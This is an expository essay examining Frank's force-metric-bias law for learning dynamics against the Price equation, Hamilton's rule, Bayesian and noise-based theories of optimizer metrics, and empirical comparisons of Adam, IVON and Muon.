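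Frank's most ambitious comparison is between natural selection and backpropagation. Backpropagation applies the chain rule through the layers of a neural network to compute gradients, which measure how much each parameter contributed to an error. Frank sees natural selection as doing something similar for genes when it passes on reproductive success. This likeness is looser, because the other decompositions divide a change that has already happened into parts that add up to the total, whereas backpropagation computes a slope, which is only the force term in the FMB law.

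The 2026 article also treats causation more cautiously than the 2025 paper does. Frank writes that the decomposition is purely algebraic and acquires a causal meaning only when someone treats the regression coefficients as real effects and decides what to hold fixed in a what-if comparison. He adds that causal interpretation is almost always partly subjective, and that economists' decades of work on the choice of reference group apply to every such decomposition. In the wage example, valuing the extra education at group B's rate of pay changes the two parts to +$3,000 and −$6,000 but leaves the total the same.

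The Price equation involves the same choice. In the example with 10% shrinkage, selection contributed +0.10 and the change in offspring contributed −0.21. Weighting the frequency changes by the offspring's trait values instead of the parents' gives +0.09 and −0.20. Both pairs sum to exactly −0.11, and there is no algebraic reason to treat either +0.10 or +0.09 as the true effect of selection.

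## The case that the law is only notation

A biologist using the Price equation can choose between two splits of the same change. For a single parameter vector, the FMB law offers an unlimited choice. Take any update Δθ, any force f and any positive-definite matrix M (one for which Mf always points at least partly along f), and define

b = Δθ − Mf

Then Δθ = Mf + b holds exactly for every update, even if the optimizer makes the network worse at each step or a program overwrites the parameters with arbitrary numbers. Because every possible update fits the equation, a good fit is not evidence for the law.

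In the Adam step worked through earlier, the slope was 2 and the parameter moved by 0.055 before weight decay. Here are three exact splits of that movement:

| Metric M | Force part, Mf | Bias b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 0.0275 | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.200 | −0.145 | 0.055 |

The first row is Frank's. In the second, the metric absorbs momentum. In the third, the force term moves the parameter nearly four times too far, and the bias term moves it back.

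Banning the bias term helps less than one might expect. If f·Δθ is positive, so that the step raises performance at least slightly to first order, then the matrix

M = ΔθΔθᵀ/(f·Δθ) + I − ffᵀ/(f·f)

is positive-definite and gives Mf = Δθ with nothing left over. Suppose performance rises only with the first of two parameters, so f = (1, 0), and the step is (0.1, 5), which goes fifty times as far sideways as uphill. The matrix with rows (0.1, 5) and (5, 251) turns that slope into exactly that step. So the claim that an update is a metric times a force amounts to the claim that it goes uphill. That does exclude something, but not much.

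The noise term is better defined. Because ξ has mean zero at each step, it is the difference between the actual step and the average step taken from the same state, and an engineer could measure it by repeating the step with fresh minibatches.

Frank does not dispute any of this. At the end of his derivation he calls the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and says its value lies in the insight and unity that the notation brings. He had met the same complaint about the Price equation years before. In his 2012 review, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he was the first to call that equation a mathematical tautology, in 1995, and that he meant it in the same sense that a Laplace transform is one. The transform rewrites an expression without adding information. He considers such equivalences useful if they make further derivations easier or reveal hidden relations.

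It is fair to judge a notation by whether it makes hard problems easier. The Laplace transform, for example, turns many differential equations into algebra that a student can do. The 2025 paper gives no comparable example, and Frank himself notes that most of its geometric results are widely known.

### What would make the split unique

Some of the freedom comes from the definitions. Frank writes that the force "often includes" the gradient, and his conclusion allows forces that come from "a different way of pushing toward improvement".

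Frank treats past gradients as unrelated to performance (γ) in the momentum method but as related to it (Cβ) in Adam. If √v equals 1 for every parameter, Adam takes the same steps as the momentum method with a suitably adjusted learning rate, so the same past gradients get contradictory labels. In a population, a regression of fitness on Δθ would show which label is right. For single vectors, Frank says that the components of bias "lose their statistical meaning", and he gives no other rule for telling Cβ from γ.

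Weight decay can be classed as either bias or force. Under plain gradient descent, it takes the same steps as a penalty subtracted from U, which would make the pull towards zero part of the gradient. The classification depends on whether "performance" means fit to the data alone or fit combined with small parameters. A Bayesian who interprets the penalty as a prior would naturally choose the second definition. Frank classes weight decay as bias but uses both terms to describe it: "The bias term imposes a static force".

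Two restrictions would remove most of this freedom. The first is to fix U before looking at any updates and define f as its gradient at the current point. The second is that M and b cannot depend on the current gradient, although they may depend on the parameters and on anything stored from earlier steps. Suppose that Mf + b and M′f + b′ give the same update for every possible f. Setting f = 0 shows that b = b′, and it follows that M = M′. Gradient descent must then have M = ηI, because M = I would require a bias of (η − 1)f, which depends on the current gradient. For momentum, the restrictions give exactly the M and b in Frank's table.

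This version of the law would have content, because it excludes an optimizer that climbs the loss, whose M would be negative. But it also excludes some good optimizers. Adam fits only approximately, since vₜ contains the square of the current gradient. Muon fits worse, because it equalises the strength of every direction in the momentum average, which a matrix chosen without knowledge of the current gradient can't do. The restrictions still don't determine how b divides into Cβ and γ. It seems that Frank's law can't be both universal and informative, at least at the level of a single step.

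### What supplies the next step

Even a unique split of one step does not determine the step after it. For populations, the missing information is easy to identify. If fitness is a straight line in the trait with slope f, and offspring match their parents, the variance after selection is

V′ = V + fμ₃ − f²V²

where μ₃, the third central moment, measures how lopsided the population is. Selection therefore narrowed the three-type population from earlier, where μ₃ is 0, and widened the lopsided one, where μ₃ is about 0.53. Calculating the next μ₃ requires the fourth moment, and so on upwards. This is the dynamic insufficiency of the Price equation: someone who has only its terms must measure the population again in every generation.

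Frank replies that the standard models of population genetics can run forward because they assume more at the start, and that any equivalent expression would run forward equally well with the same assumptions. He is right. For example, if the trait θ has a Gaussian distribution with variance V and fitness is proportional to e^(fθ), selection moves the mean by fV and leaves V unchanged. With V = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the mean rises by 0.1 in every generation for as long as the assumptions hold. But the forecast depends on assuming the Gaussian distribution and the exponential fitness.

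Tracking the whole distribution instead of an average removes only part of the difficulty. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, derives a version of the equation for categories such as colour, which describes how selection changes the share of every type. It gives the shares after one round, but not the fitnesses needed for the next.

An optimizer's assumptions are part of its definition. Adam's state consists of the parameters, two running averages and a step count. This state, the loss function and the order of the data together determine every later step. Most of the state can be recovered from Frank's terms. In the worked step, M = 0.005 implies that √v is 2, and b = 0.045 implies that the previous running average was 1. Combining that average with the slope of 2 gives the new average, 1.1.

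The terms leave out the next slope. Consider gradient descent from θ = 0 with η = 0.1 on two performance functions, U = 2θ − ½θ² and U = 2θ − 10θ². Both have a slope of 2 at the start, so M, f and b are identical and both runs move to 0.2. The slopes there are 1.8 and −2, so the first run moves forward another 0.18 and the second moves back 0.2 to where it began.

So the predictions come from the loss function and the update rule, and labelling the parts does not improve them. Running the rule forward is also just training the network. A real prediction would let us learn something about the end of a run without performing it, and for that we need to know how the slope and the metric change during the run.

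### The same argument in biology

Matthijs van Veelen, a theorist in the economics department of the University of Amsterdam, has been criticising the Price equation since 2005. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), he argued that because the equation is so general, its terms become meaningless outside certain simple models. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), he built on that criticism to construct such a rule.

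The usual regression form of the Price equation fits a straight line to fitness. Van Veelen shows that fitting a quadratic instead, or any longer formula that includes a constant and a linear term, gives another equation of the same kind. Each one is an exact identity for every possible pair of generations. He illustrates this with two simulated populations, each with 2,500 parents at every gene score p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A parent's expected number of offspring is 1 + p in one population and 1 + p² in the other.

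| True rule | Formula fitted | Coefficient of p | Coefficient of p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + p | Linear | 0.982 | – |
| 1 + p | Quadratic | 0.998 | −0.016 |
| 1 + p² | Linear | 0.984 | – |
| 1 + p² | Quadratic | 0.040 | 0.944 |

In the third row the linear coefficient is 0.984, although the true linear effect is zero. The Price equation built on it is still exact. The coefficient also depends on the distribution of scores in the population. With this fitness rule and a symmetric distribution, it equals twice the mean score, so it would be 1.0 at a mean of 0.5 and 1.2 at a mean of 0.6, with no change in how genes affect offspring numbers.

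Biologists often call such drift in the coefficients "dynamic insufficiency". Van Veelen objects that the drift comes from misspecification, which means using too simple a statistical model. He reserves "dynamic insufficiency" for models that lack a fact needed to predict the next generation, such as which individuals will interact.

Frank's population force has the same weakness. In the earlier example with U = θ³, the slope was 1.00 for a widely spread population and 2.92 for a narrower one, although U was the same. A gradient at a point does not have this problem, so the single network is the easier case here.

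George Price seems to have had a related worry. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in August 1973 that his equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

Hamilton's rule for altruism shows most clearly why this matters. Under this rule, a gene for helping others spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient and r their genetic relatedness. Suppose c = 1, b = 4 and r = ½. Then rb − c = +1, and the gene spreads. We could instead regress fitness on the individual's own gene alone. The coefficient is also +1, so this second rule also predicts the direction of selection correctly, but it makes altruism appear to benefit the altruist. Nobody uses the second rule for social behaviour, and van Veelen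 argues that inaccuracy cannot be the reason.

Van Veelen chooses the equation whose coefficients stay constant as the population changes or, with real data, the one that statistical tests support. When two social partners' genes interact, this gives a longer version of Hamilton's rule, with a second benefit and a second relatedness. A reviewer of his paper traced both this approach and its main rival to the biologist David Queller. Queller's 1985 approach adds terms for interactions, while his 1992 approach keeps Hamilton's rule intact and lets the benefit b and cost c vary with gene frequencies. The reviewer noted that kin selection researchers have mostly adopted the 1992 approach. Frank's law resembles that approach, since its formula stays fixed while the meaning of its terms changes from case to case.

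Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, offers the best defence of the equation as it stands. In 2012, van Veelen and three colleagues had compared it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other team, which is true but useless. Gardner answers that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. On this view, the equation is meant to define selection, while forecasting requires models with specific assumptions. Such models can give examples of selection but can't define it in general, because their assumptions don't always hold.

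Gardner's main example is the long dispute over whether altruism evolves through benefits to relatives or to groups. A multiple regression splits the covariance of fitness and trait into terms that give Hamilton's rule. The same covariance can also be split into parts between and within groups. Both methods describe the same change, and Gardner concludes that biologists had spent decades arguing over very little. Lehtonen, in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory*, also treats the equation as a basis for both theories. Van Veelen has rejected the claim of equivalence in several papers.

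The two sides agree on the algebra. Gardner stresses that slope times variance gives the effect of selection on the mean however badly the line fits. Van Veelen accepts this but denies that it makes the slope informative. The longer rule doesn't predict anything by itself either. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on that rule, points out that the outcome of selection still has to be specified in advance, as in the older version.

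Gardner's defence probably does not carry over to optimizers. He says that a covariance describes selection only if one of its variables is a growth factor for shares of a whole, and that selection also needs units, a set of units to select among, and a character on which they differ. A lone parameter vector has no other units to compete with and no share that could grow. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* makes the related point that the assumptions used to derive the Price equation, starting with a set of parents and a set of offspring, limit its scope. The Price equation may well define selection, but that doesn't give the FMB law a similar role for a network that undergoes no selection.

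### When the terms describe causes

Words like "force" and "bias" suggest causes, and biologists usually interpret the two Price terms causally too. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that this interpretation is legitimate only if it rests on a causal model, a set of explicit assumptions about which variables affect which.

One reason is that a trait can covary with fitness without affecting it. If tall plants leave more seeds only because both height and seed number depend on rich soil, the slope f of fitness on height is positive, but making a plant taller would not give it more seeds.

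The other reason would remain even if we defined selection as only an association between trait and fitness. Okasha and Otsuka ask what the change would have been with one cause removed. In the earlier example with 10% shrinkage, the mean fell by 0.11. Without the shrinkage it would have risen by 0.10, so shrinkage made a difference of −0.21. With equal fitnesses it would have fallen by 0.20, so selection made a difference of +0.09. The two differences add up to −0.12 rather than −0.11 because both include Cov(w,Δθ), which is −0.01. This term is Frank's Cβ. He assigns it to bias, but on Okasha and Otsuka's analysis it is equally an effect of selection.

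They also point out that an individual without offspring has no offspring value, so we must choose one, and the choice affects Frank's γ. Suppose the three types have fitnesses of 0, 1 and 2. The total bias is −0.25 whatever we choose, because the childless type's change is multiplied by its fitness of zero. If we follow Price and record a change of zero for that type, γ is −0.175 and Cβ is −0.075. If we record the change of −0.1 that its offspring would have shown, γ is −0.20 and Cβ is −0.05. Okasha and Otsuka prefer the second convention for causal questions.

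A causal model is easier to give for an optimizer than for a population, because the program is the model. No confounder like rich soil can create a false slope, since the gradient is the actual response of the loss to a change in the parameter. Anyone can also repeat a step with one component switched off. For the momentum method, the contributions of the current gradient and past gradients measured this way add up exactly to the full step.

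For Adam, the separate effects of the current and past gradients don't quite add up to the whole step. In the worked step, with v at 4 before and after the update and β₂ = 0.95, setting the current gradient to zero reduces the step from 0.055 to about 0.0462, a difference of 0.0088. Erasing the past gradients from the momentum average reduces it by 0.045. Together these make 0.0538, and the missing 0.0012 arises because the current gradient also affects the metric. At the default β₂ of 0.999 the discrepancy is negligible. Frank's split of an Adam step is therefore a good causal account at some settings and a rougher one at others, and his equation alone isn't enough to show this.

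In his 2026 article, Frank agrees that causal meaning depends on added assumptions, but he thinks they are simple. In his view, Otsuka, Okasha and others have built "increasingly elaborate formal machinery" to reach a conclusion that follows from the chain rule. This understates their result. They show that the effects of separate causes need not add up to the total, whereas the parts given by the chain rule always do. Frank's practical argument is better. We can rarely calculate how a whole system will respond to a change, so most learning methods vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, as gradient descent does with partial derivatives. He sees no way to settle the disagreement between those who find such isolation misleading and those who find it useful, and he recommends understanding both views.

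Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticizes Okasha and Otsuka on different grounds. He argues that they motivate their analysis with hidden common causes, which make causal effects impossible to estimate, and then set those causes aside for simplicity. He also finds their use of counterfactuals poorly justified and thinks that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account.

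A derivative measures the response to a small change in one quantity, so using it doesn't require deciding what a population without selection would look like. However, it doesn't divide the total into shares. For the same Adam step with β₂ = 0.95, the derivative of the step with respect to the current gradient is about 0.0036, whereas Frank's metric is 0.005. The derivative is smaller because a steeper gradient also raises v, which shortens the step. For the momentum method, the derivative and Frank's metric are identical.

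Otsuka has also worked in the opposite direction, starting with causal models of selection and reproduction and deriving from their assumptions the covariances and other statistics that predict evolutionary change.

### More than a shared form

Many respected laws predict nothing without further assumptions. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* suggests interpreting the Price equation as what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a symbolic generalization, a template from which scientists build specific models. The standard example is Newton's F = ma, which predicts nothing until we add a law for the force, such as gravity. But the law of gravity gives the force before anyone measures the acceleration. If physicists defined each force as whatever made the equation balance, F = ma would be as uninformative as b = Δθ − Mf.

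Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), argued that a real unification needs a pattern that is stringent as well as widely applicable. His example of an empty one is "God wants this to happen, whatever God wants happens, so it happens", which covers every fact but explains none because it puts no limit on what "this" may be. The FMB law is stringent when its bias term b is barred from depending on the current gradient, but not when b is free.

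In *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), Wayne Myrvold proposed a different test, under which a theory unifies two phenomena if it makes each informative about the other. Selection and Bayesian updating meet it easily. If fitnesses are constant, the fittest type's share of the population approaches one, and the same calculation shows that the probability of the hypothesis that best predicts a repeated observation also approaches one.

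We can learn less from the match between selection and gradient descent. A trait variance of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.5 produce the same first step, but selection often uses up the variance, while the learning rate stays at 0.5 until an engineer changes it. To learn about one process from the other over many steps, we would need a theory of where each metric comes from.

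## The case for theories that say where the metric comes from

A theory of the metric adds an assumption that ties M to something measurable, such as the noise in the gradient or the curvature of the loss, so measurements can show that the theory is false. At least three such assumptions, about noise, Bayesian inference and the choice of a distance, lead to something close to Adam.

### A power of the noise

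*Geometric Learning Dynamics* (Vanchurin, 2025) models networks, populations and physical systems with one equation, noisy gradient descent on a space with its own geometry. Vanchurin uses "metric" as geometers do, for the matrix g that defines the squared length of a step, ΔθᵀgΔθ. The update multiplies the slope by the inverse of g, so a large entry in g means a short step. Frank's M is therefore γg⁻¹, where γ is the learning rate.

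The other ingredient is the noise covariance κ, which describes how much the gradient fluctuates around its average. In minibatch training, κ is the covariance of the sampling error. Vanchurin assumes that the geometry follows the noise through a power law:

g ∝ κ^α

The FMB law lets M and the noise term vary independently, whereas here κ determines both. Suppose γ = 1 and two parameters have gradients with noise standard deviations of 2 and 0.1:

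| α | M, noisy parameter | M, quiet parameter | Random part of step, noisy | Random part of step, quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |

Vanchurin assigns α = 0 to stochastic gradient descent, ½ to AdaBelief (a variant of Adam) and 1 to the natural gradient. At α = ½, the random part of a step has the same size for every parameter. He considers this suitable for a learner that is still exploring, and suggests switching to a flat metric once it has found a good solution. The combined metric g = √(ε² + κ) makes this switch as the noise falls.

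The power law gives an Adam-like update if we set α = ½, keep only the diagonal of κ and estimate it with a running average. AdaBelief averages squared deviations from the mean gradient, which is a direct estimate of κ. Adam averages squared gradients, so its v also contains the squared mean. Vanchurin takes the exponents from existing algorithms, and the theory doesn't require Adam's to be ½. His equation also uses only the current gradient, so momentum has to be added separately.

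His derivation for classical evolution starts with random jumps that have mean zero and covariance C. Selection accepts a jump with probability ½ if it leaves the loss unchanged, and with probability of about ½ − (β/4)ΔL if it changes the loss by a small ΔL, where β is the strength of selection. Multiply each jump by its acceptance probability and average. The ½ contributes nothing, because the jumps cancel, and what remains is

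Δθ̄ = −(β/4)C∇L

This has the form of the Lande equation, although C here describes proposed mutations rather than the variation among living individuals. C is the same everywhere, so a change of coordinates can turn it into a multiple of the identity matrix. Vanchurin therefore assigns classical evolution to α = 0.

The α = 1 regime is the most speculative. He derives an equation resembling Schrödinger's there by also assuming that shifting the average fluctuation by a fixed amount has no observable effect. He also suggests that biological complexity may have emerged when some variables began to follow α = ½, between fast ones with α = 1 and slow ones with α = 0. He acknowledges that he has not done the analysis needed to establish such a transition.

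A harder problem for the theory is that every exponent except 1 depends on the choice of units. If we measure one parameter in units ten times smaller, its M must grow by a factor of 100 to describe the same movement. The noise variance falls by a factor of 100, so the power law with α = ½ raises M by a factor of only 10. Adam depends on units in the same way, so this doesn't undermine the classification of optimizers. But it is hard to reconcile with Vanchurin's aim of equations that keep their form in any coordinates, and anyone who wants to measure α in a population would have to choose the units first.

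### The Lande equation as gradient ascent

Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, gives populations a metric by a different route. He asks for the most random distribution of genotypes (the one with maximum entropy) that has a given mean and a given average squared distance from it. In coordinates where the metric is locally flat, the answer is a round Gaussian cloud, whose covariance is a multiple of the identity. Rescaling makes it exactly the identity, like the metric. Covariances and inverse metrics change in the same way under a change of coordinates, so the two remain equal in every coordinate system. If traits depend smoothly on genotypes, the equality carries over to phenotypes:

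G⁻¹ = C

Here G is the metric on traits and C is now the covariance of traits among individuals. He then derives the Lande equation from the Price equation, with C multiplying the gradient of log fitness, and replaces C with G⁻¹:

dx̄/dt = G⁻¹∇F

where x̄ is the mean phenotype and F is log fitness. This is gradient ascent in a curved space, or "covariant" gradient ascent.

The identification seems closer to a definition than a discovery. Any invertible covariance matrix becomes the identity in suitable coordinates, and Vanchurin gives no separate way to measure the distance between phenotypes. Up to this point, his result is Frank's remark that a covariance matrix is just a metric matrix, supported by a maximum-entropy argument.

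The testable part is again the relation between g and κ. Let c be the covariance of genotypes among individuals and K the covariance of evolutionary changes over time. Vanchurin's equations give c = g⁻¹ and K = g⁻¹κg⁻¹, so the power law implies

K = c^(2 − 1/α)

Suppose the variances among individuals in three independent directions are 4, 2 and 1. With α = 1, the variances of the changes over time must also be in the ratio 4:2:1. With α = ½, they must be equal. Some exponent fits almost any ratio between two directions, so a test needs the third. If the variances of the changes in the first and last directions are in the ratio 4:1, the variance in the middle direction must be twice that in the last.

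The paper also considers an Adam-like metric, g = κ^½ + εI, which predicts that directions with more variation among individuals should fluctuate less over time. But if chance alone picks N parents from a population, their mean varies with covariance c/N, so the most variable directions fluctuate most. When counted as part of the noise, this drift corresponds to α = 1 in any units. Small populations, where drift is strong, therefore seem unlikely to behave like Adam.

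Vanchurin offers no new data but cites studies in which a few directions hold most of the genetic variance, with an effective number of directions of around 100 for genomes with about a billion positions. Such a c is far from the identity, which excludes α = 0 in the coordinates of those studies. But he reports that nobody has measured κ or K directly, which would require records over many generations and a way to separate selection from random fluctuation. The 2026 paper therefore leaves evolution's exponent open, whereas the 2025 paper assigned 0 to the classical models. According to the 2025 paper, finding a biological mechanism that stores information about past fluctuations, as Adam does in v, would support the wider theory.

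### A distribution over parameters

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, make a network's M a covariance by replacing its single parameter vector with a probability distribution q over possible parameters. They assume that the learner minimises

E_q(L) − H(q)

where E_q(L) is the average loss under q and H(q) is the entropy, which is larger when q is more spread out. The learner takes natural-gradient steps on the numbers that define q. If q is a Gaussian with mean m and inverse covariance S, the steps are

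S ← (1 − ρ)S + ρE_q(∇²L)

m ← m − ρS⁻¹E_q(∇L)

Here ρ is the learning rate and the second line uses the new S. Frank's M is ρS⁻¹, the learning rate times the covariance of q. Unlike the FMB law, the rule also gives the next M. For a loss with constant curvature 4, starting from S = 1 with ρ = 0.1, S rises to 1.3, then 1.57, and converges to 4. With ρ = 1, S reaches 4 immediately and the step in m is a Newton step. If the covariance is fixed, the rule reduces to gradient descent with the gradient averaged over q.

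For simple enough models, a single step with ρ = 1 is Bayes' rule. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) shows this by writing Bayes' rule as an addition. In the earlier Kalman filter example, the estimate was 10 with variance 4, and the measurement was 13 with variance 2. The inverse variances add up to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The estimate and the measurement, each multiplied by its inverse variance, add up to 2.5 + 6.5 = 9, and 9/0.75 gives the new estimate of 12.

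Getting from the rule to Adam takes more work. Khan and Rue use a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance and then make five approximations:

- They evaluate the gradient at the mean of q instead of averaging over q.
- They estimate it from a minibatch.
- They replace the curvature with the squared minibatch gradient.
- They divide by the square root of the resulting scale.
- They update the scale at a slower rate than the parameters.

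Momentum requires an extra term in the rule as well.

The two changes to the scale matter most. The first replaces the average of the squared gradients in a minibatch, which is often a reasonable estimate of curvature, with the square of their average, which is a poor one. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −1, the average of the squares is 5, but the square of the average is 1. The second change, taking the square root, weakens the correction. If the scale is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, their M values differ by a factor of 100 under the rule but only 10 under Adam. Khan and Rue do not claim that Adam works well because it comes from the rule.

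A better test of the assumption is to undo the approximations and see if training improves. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) does this with an optimizer called IVON. At each step, IVON draws a random set of parameters from q, computes the gradient there, and divides it by an estimate of the curvature, without taking a square root. The curvature estimate is the gradient times the random displacement, divided by the variance of q. Averaged over many draws, this is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the regression slope of the gradient on the parameter across an imagined population of perturbed networks.

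On GPT-2 language models with 125 million, 355 million and 773 million parameters, IVON reached perplexities of 17.9, 14.1 and 12.6, against 18.1, 14.5 and 13.0 for AdamW. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The two optimizers used nearly the same computing resources. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, accuracy was 77.5% with IVON, 75.2% with AdamW and 76.6% with ordinary SGD, so AdamW was a weak baseline there. The confidence of models trained with IVON also matched their accuracy much more closely than with AdamW.

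*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) replaces AdamW with IVON in a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, and *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses IVON's random draws to make a language model try more varied answers during reinforcement learning. However, in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which presents a competing method, IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs with an 83-weight network, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

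These results support the rule as a way of designing optimizers. They are weaker evidence for the rule as an explanation of Adam, because IVON and Adam behave differently. *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) found that IVON settles where the curvature, rescaled by the metric, is lower than is typical for Adam.

### Where the square root could come from

The square root has a simpler explanation if the Gaussian describes the gradients instead of the parameters. Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026), in *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, assume that each minibatch gradient is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance Σ change slowly. They divide the estimated mean by the square root of Σ, so the noise has the same size in every direction. This is Vanchurin's α = ½, and equalizing the noise gives a statistical reason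 for that exponent.

Their approach also accounts for momentum. Given the new gradient g and the previous estimates, the most probable value of the mean is βm̂ + (1 − β)g, where m̂ is the old estimate of the mean. This is the usual running average. On this theory, the past gradients that Frank classes as bias are evidence about the current slope.

With a diagonal covariance, the result is a method called Centered Adam. It divides the mean gradient by the square root of the noise variance, while Adam adds the squared mean to the variance before taking the root. If the mean gradient is 1 and the noise variance is 3, Adam's ratio is 1/√4 = 0.50 and Centered Adam's is 1/√3 = 0.58. If the noise variance is 0.01, Adam's ratio is about 1 and Centered Adam's is 10.

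Centering made little difference in training. Centered Adam performed as well as Adam on GPT-2-type models. A related method, tested on a 124-million-parameter model, ended with a loss of 3.373 when centered and 3.376 when uncentered. So we can't tell from these experiments whether the metric should follow the noise alone.

### Steepest descent under another norm

In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) assume that an optimizer chooses the step that gains the most performance for its length, and that the designer decides in advance how to measure length. Their argument needs neither noise nor curvature. Frank's argument for Mf has the same structure, but he measures length with a quadratic formula, while Bernstein and Newhouse also allow other norms (measures of length).

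Suppose the length of a step is the largest change in any single parameter. Once one parameter has moved by 0.01, moving all the others by 0.01 adds nothing to the length. The best step of a given length therefore moves every parameter by the same amount, each in the direction that improves performance, which is the rule called sign descent. For example, slopes of 3 and −0.1 give changes of +0.01 and −0.01.

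Adam becomes sign descent when we switch off its averaging. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, m is the current gradient and √v is its absolute value, so their ratio is 1 or −1. The derivation is exact, but it leaves out momentum and all memory of past gradients. Bernstein and Newhouse suggest that averaging smooths the method and makes it more robust to minibatch noise, and say its precise role may still be an open problem.

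No fixed matrix can reproduce sign descent, because multiplying a sum of vectors by a fixed matrix gives the sum of the separate products. Sign descent turns slopes of (3, −1) and (−2, 2) into the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which add to (0, 0), but it turns the sum of the slopes, (1, 1), into the direction (1, 1). We can still write sign descent as Mf, but only if M changes with the current gradient.

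Measuring length by the largest single change ignores how a network's parameters are arranged in layers. Bernstein and Newhouse show that the same rule also follows from a norm defined layer by layer, and then ask which norm suits each kind of layer. For an ordinary weight matrix they propose the spectral norm, which measures a change to the matrix by the most it can stretch an input vector of unit length. In a linear model with squared error and inputs of standard length, the loss after a step is at most the linear prediction plus a constant times the squared spectral norm of the step. Minimising this bound gives a step in the direction of −UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the gradient, which is also the update that an older optimizer, Shampoo, makes with its averaging switched off.

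The two norms can lead to different steps. Take a gradient matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), whose independent directions have strengths 4 and 2. Every entry has sign 1, and a matrix of ones has strengths 2 and 0, so sign descent drops the weaker direction. UVᵀ is the identity matrix, which gives both directions a strength of 1.

Muon applies this operation to the momentum average. Keller Jordan and colleagues, including Bernstein and Newhouse, released it later in 2024. Its success supports using the spectral norm to design optimizers, but other assumptions also lead to Muon. Parshakova and colleagues derive it by treating the gradient as a noisy observation of a hidden matrix whose directions all have equal strength.

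Information about noise also helped. Rescaling the gradient by its estimated noise before applying Muon improved the result in 21 of 24 paired runs on small GPT models. The norm-based theory gives no reason to expect this improvement. Another optimizer, NorMuon, did about as well as the rescaled version of Muon, and slightly better on a medium-sized model.

### How much Muon gains

Recent measurements mostly favour Muon over AdamW per training step or per unit of compute. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found that Muon reached a given language-modelling loss with 1.55 times less compute than AdamW, and a variant with 2.01 times less. As compute increased, the loss fell at nearly the same rate for all three optimizers, so Muon's advantage remained a constant factor.

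*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on generative models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss through most of training, and its best sample-quality score was 12.9–19.1% better. But each Muon step takes longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

The largest example is Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Kimi K2 also used a clipping step to keep its attention layers stable, so Muon alone doesn't explain the stability. *Dion3* (2026) adds that Moonshot benefited from helpful circumstances, including an architecture of many small matrices and software that happened to store them conveniently. The run shows that Muon works at this scale, but without a matching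 AdamW run it doesn't show how much Muon saves.

Tuning complicates all such comparisons. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Muon did 13.66% worse on the validation measure with a randomly chosen tested setting than with its best one, and AdamW did 7.52% worse. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, re-examined a form of weight decay for Muon that appeared to reduce compute by a factor of 1.52 compared with the usual form. Most of the saving disappeared once each version had its own tuned settings. A small advantage remained and grew with model size, though the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

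The norm-based approach has also produced a prediction about whole runs. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyses a model that learns associations whose frequencies follow a power law. For one such distribution, the loss under Muon falls roughly as 1/T² after T steps, while under gradient descent it can fall no faster than about 1/√T. Cutting the loss by a factor of 100 would then take about 10 times as many steps with Muon and at least 10,000 times as many with gradient descent. Muon also scaled better in experiments on artificial data and small language models. This is consistent with the constant factor found against AdamW, because plain gradient descent is a much weaker baseline.

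Muon's metric seems to follow a regular pattern. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracked the singular values of the normalised momentum in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After a short initial period, the values settled at levels that depended on the type of layer and fell predictably with model size. They determine the M that Muon applies to the momentum average, so the trend can be used to forecast part of the metric in a larger model. This forecast is based on measurements rather than derived from the choice of norm.

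### What each theory excludes

Several assumptions lead to Adam or something near it, so deriving Adam is weak evidence for any of them. They disagree more usefully about batch size. A batch four times larger cuts the noise variance to a quarter and leaves the average gradient and the curvature unchanged. With the learning rate also unchanged, the average step should respond as follows:

| Account | When noise dominates the gradient | When noise is negligible |
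|---|---|---|
| FMB law with free terms | Any change | Any change |
| Power law, g ∝ κ^α | Grows by a factor of 4^α | Grows by a factor of 4^α |
| Bayesian learning rule | No change | No change |
| Sign descent | Nearly doubles | No change |
| Adam | Nearly doubles | Almost no change |

Noise shrinks sign descent's average step because it often flips the sign of a weak gradient. If the mean gradient is 0.1 and the noise standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, the average step rises from 4% to 8% of the maximum. Adam's average step also doubles, because √v halves.

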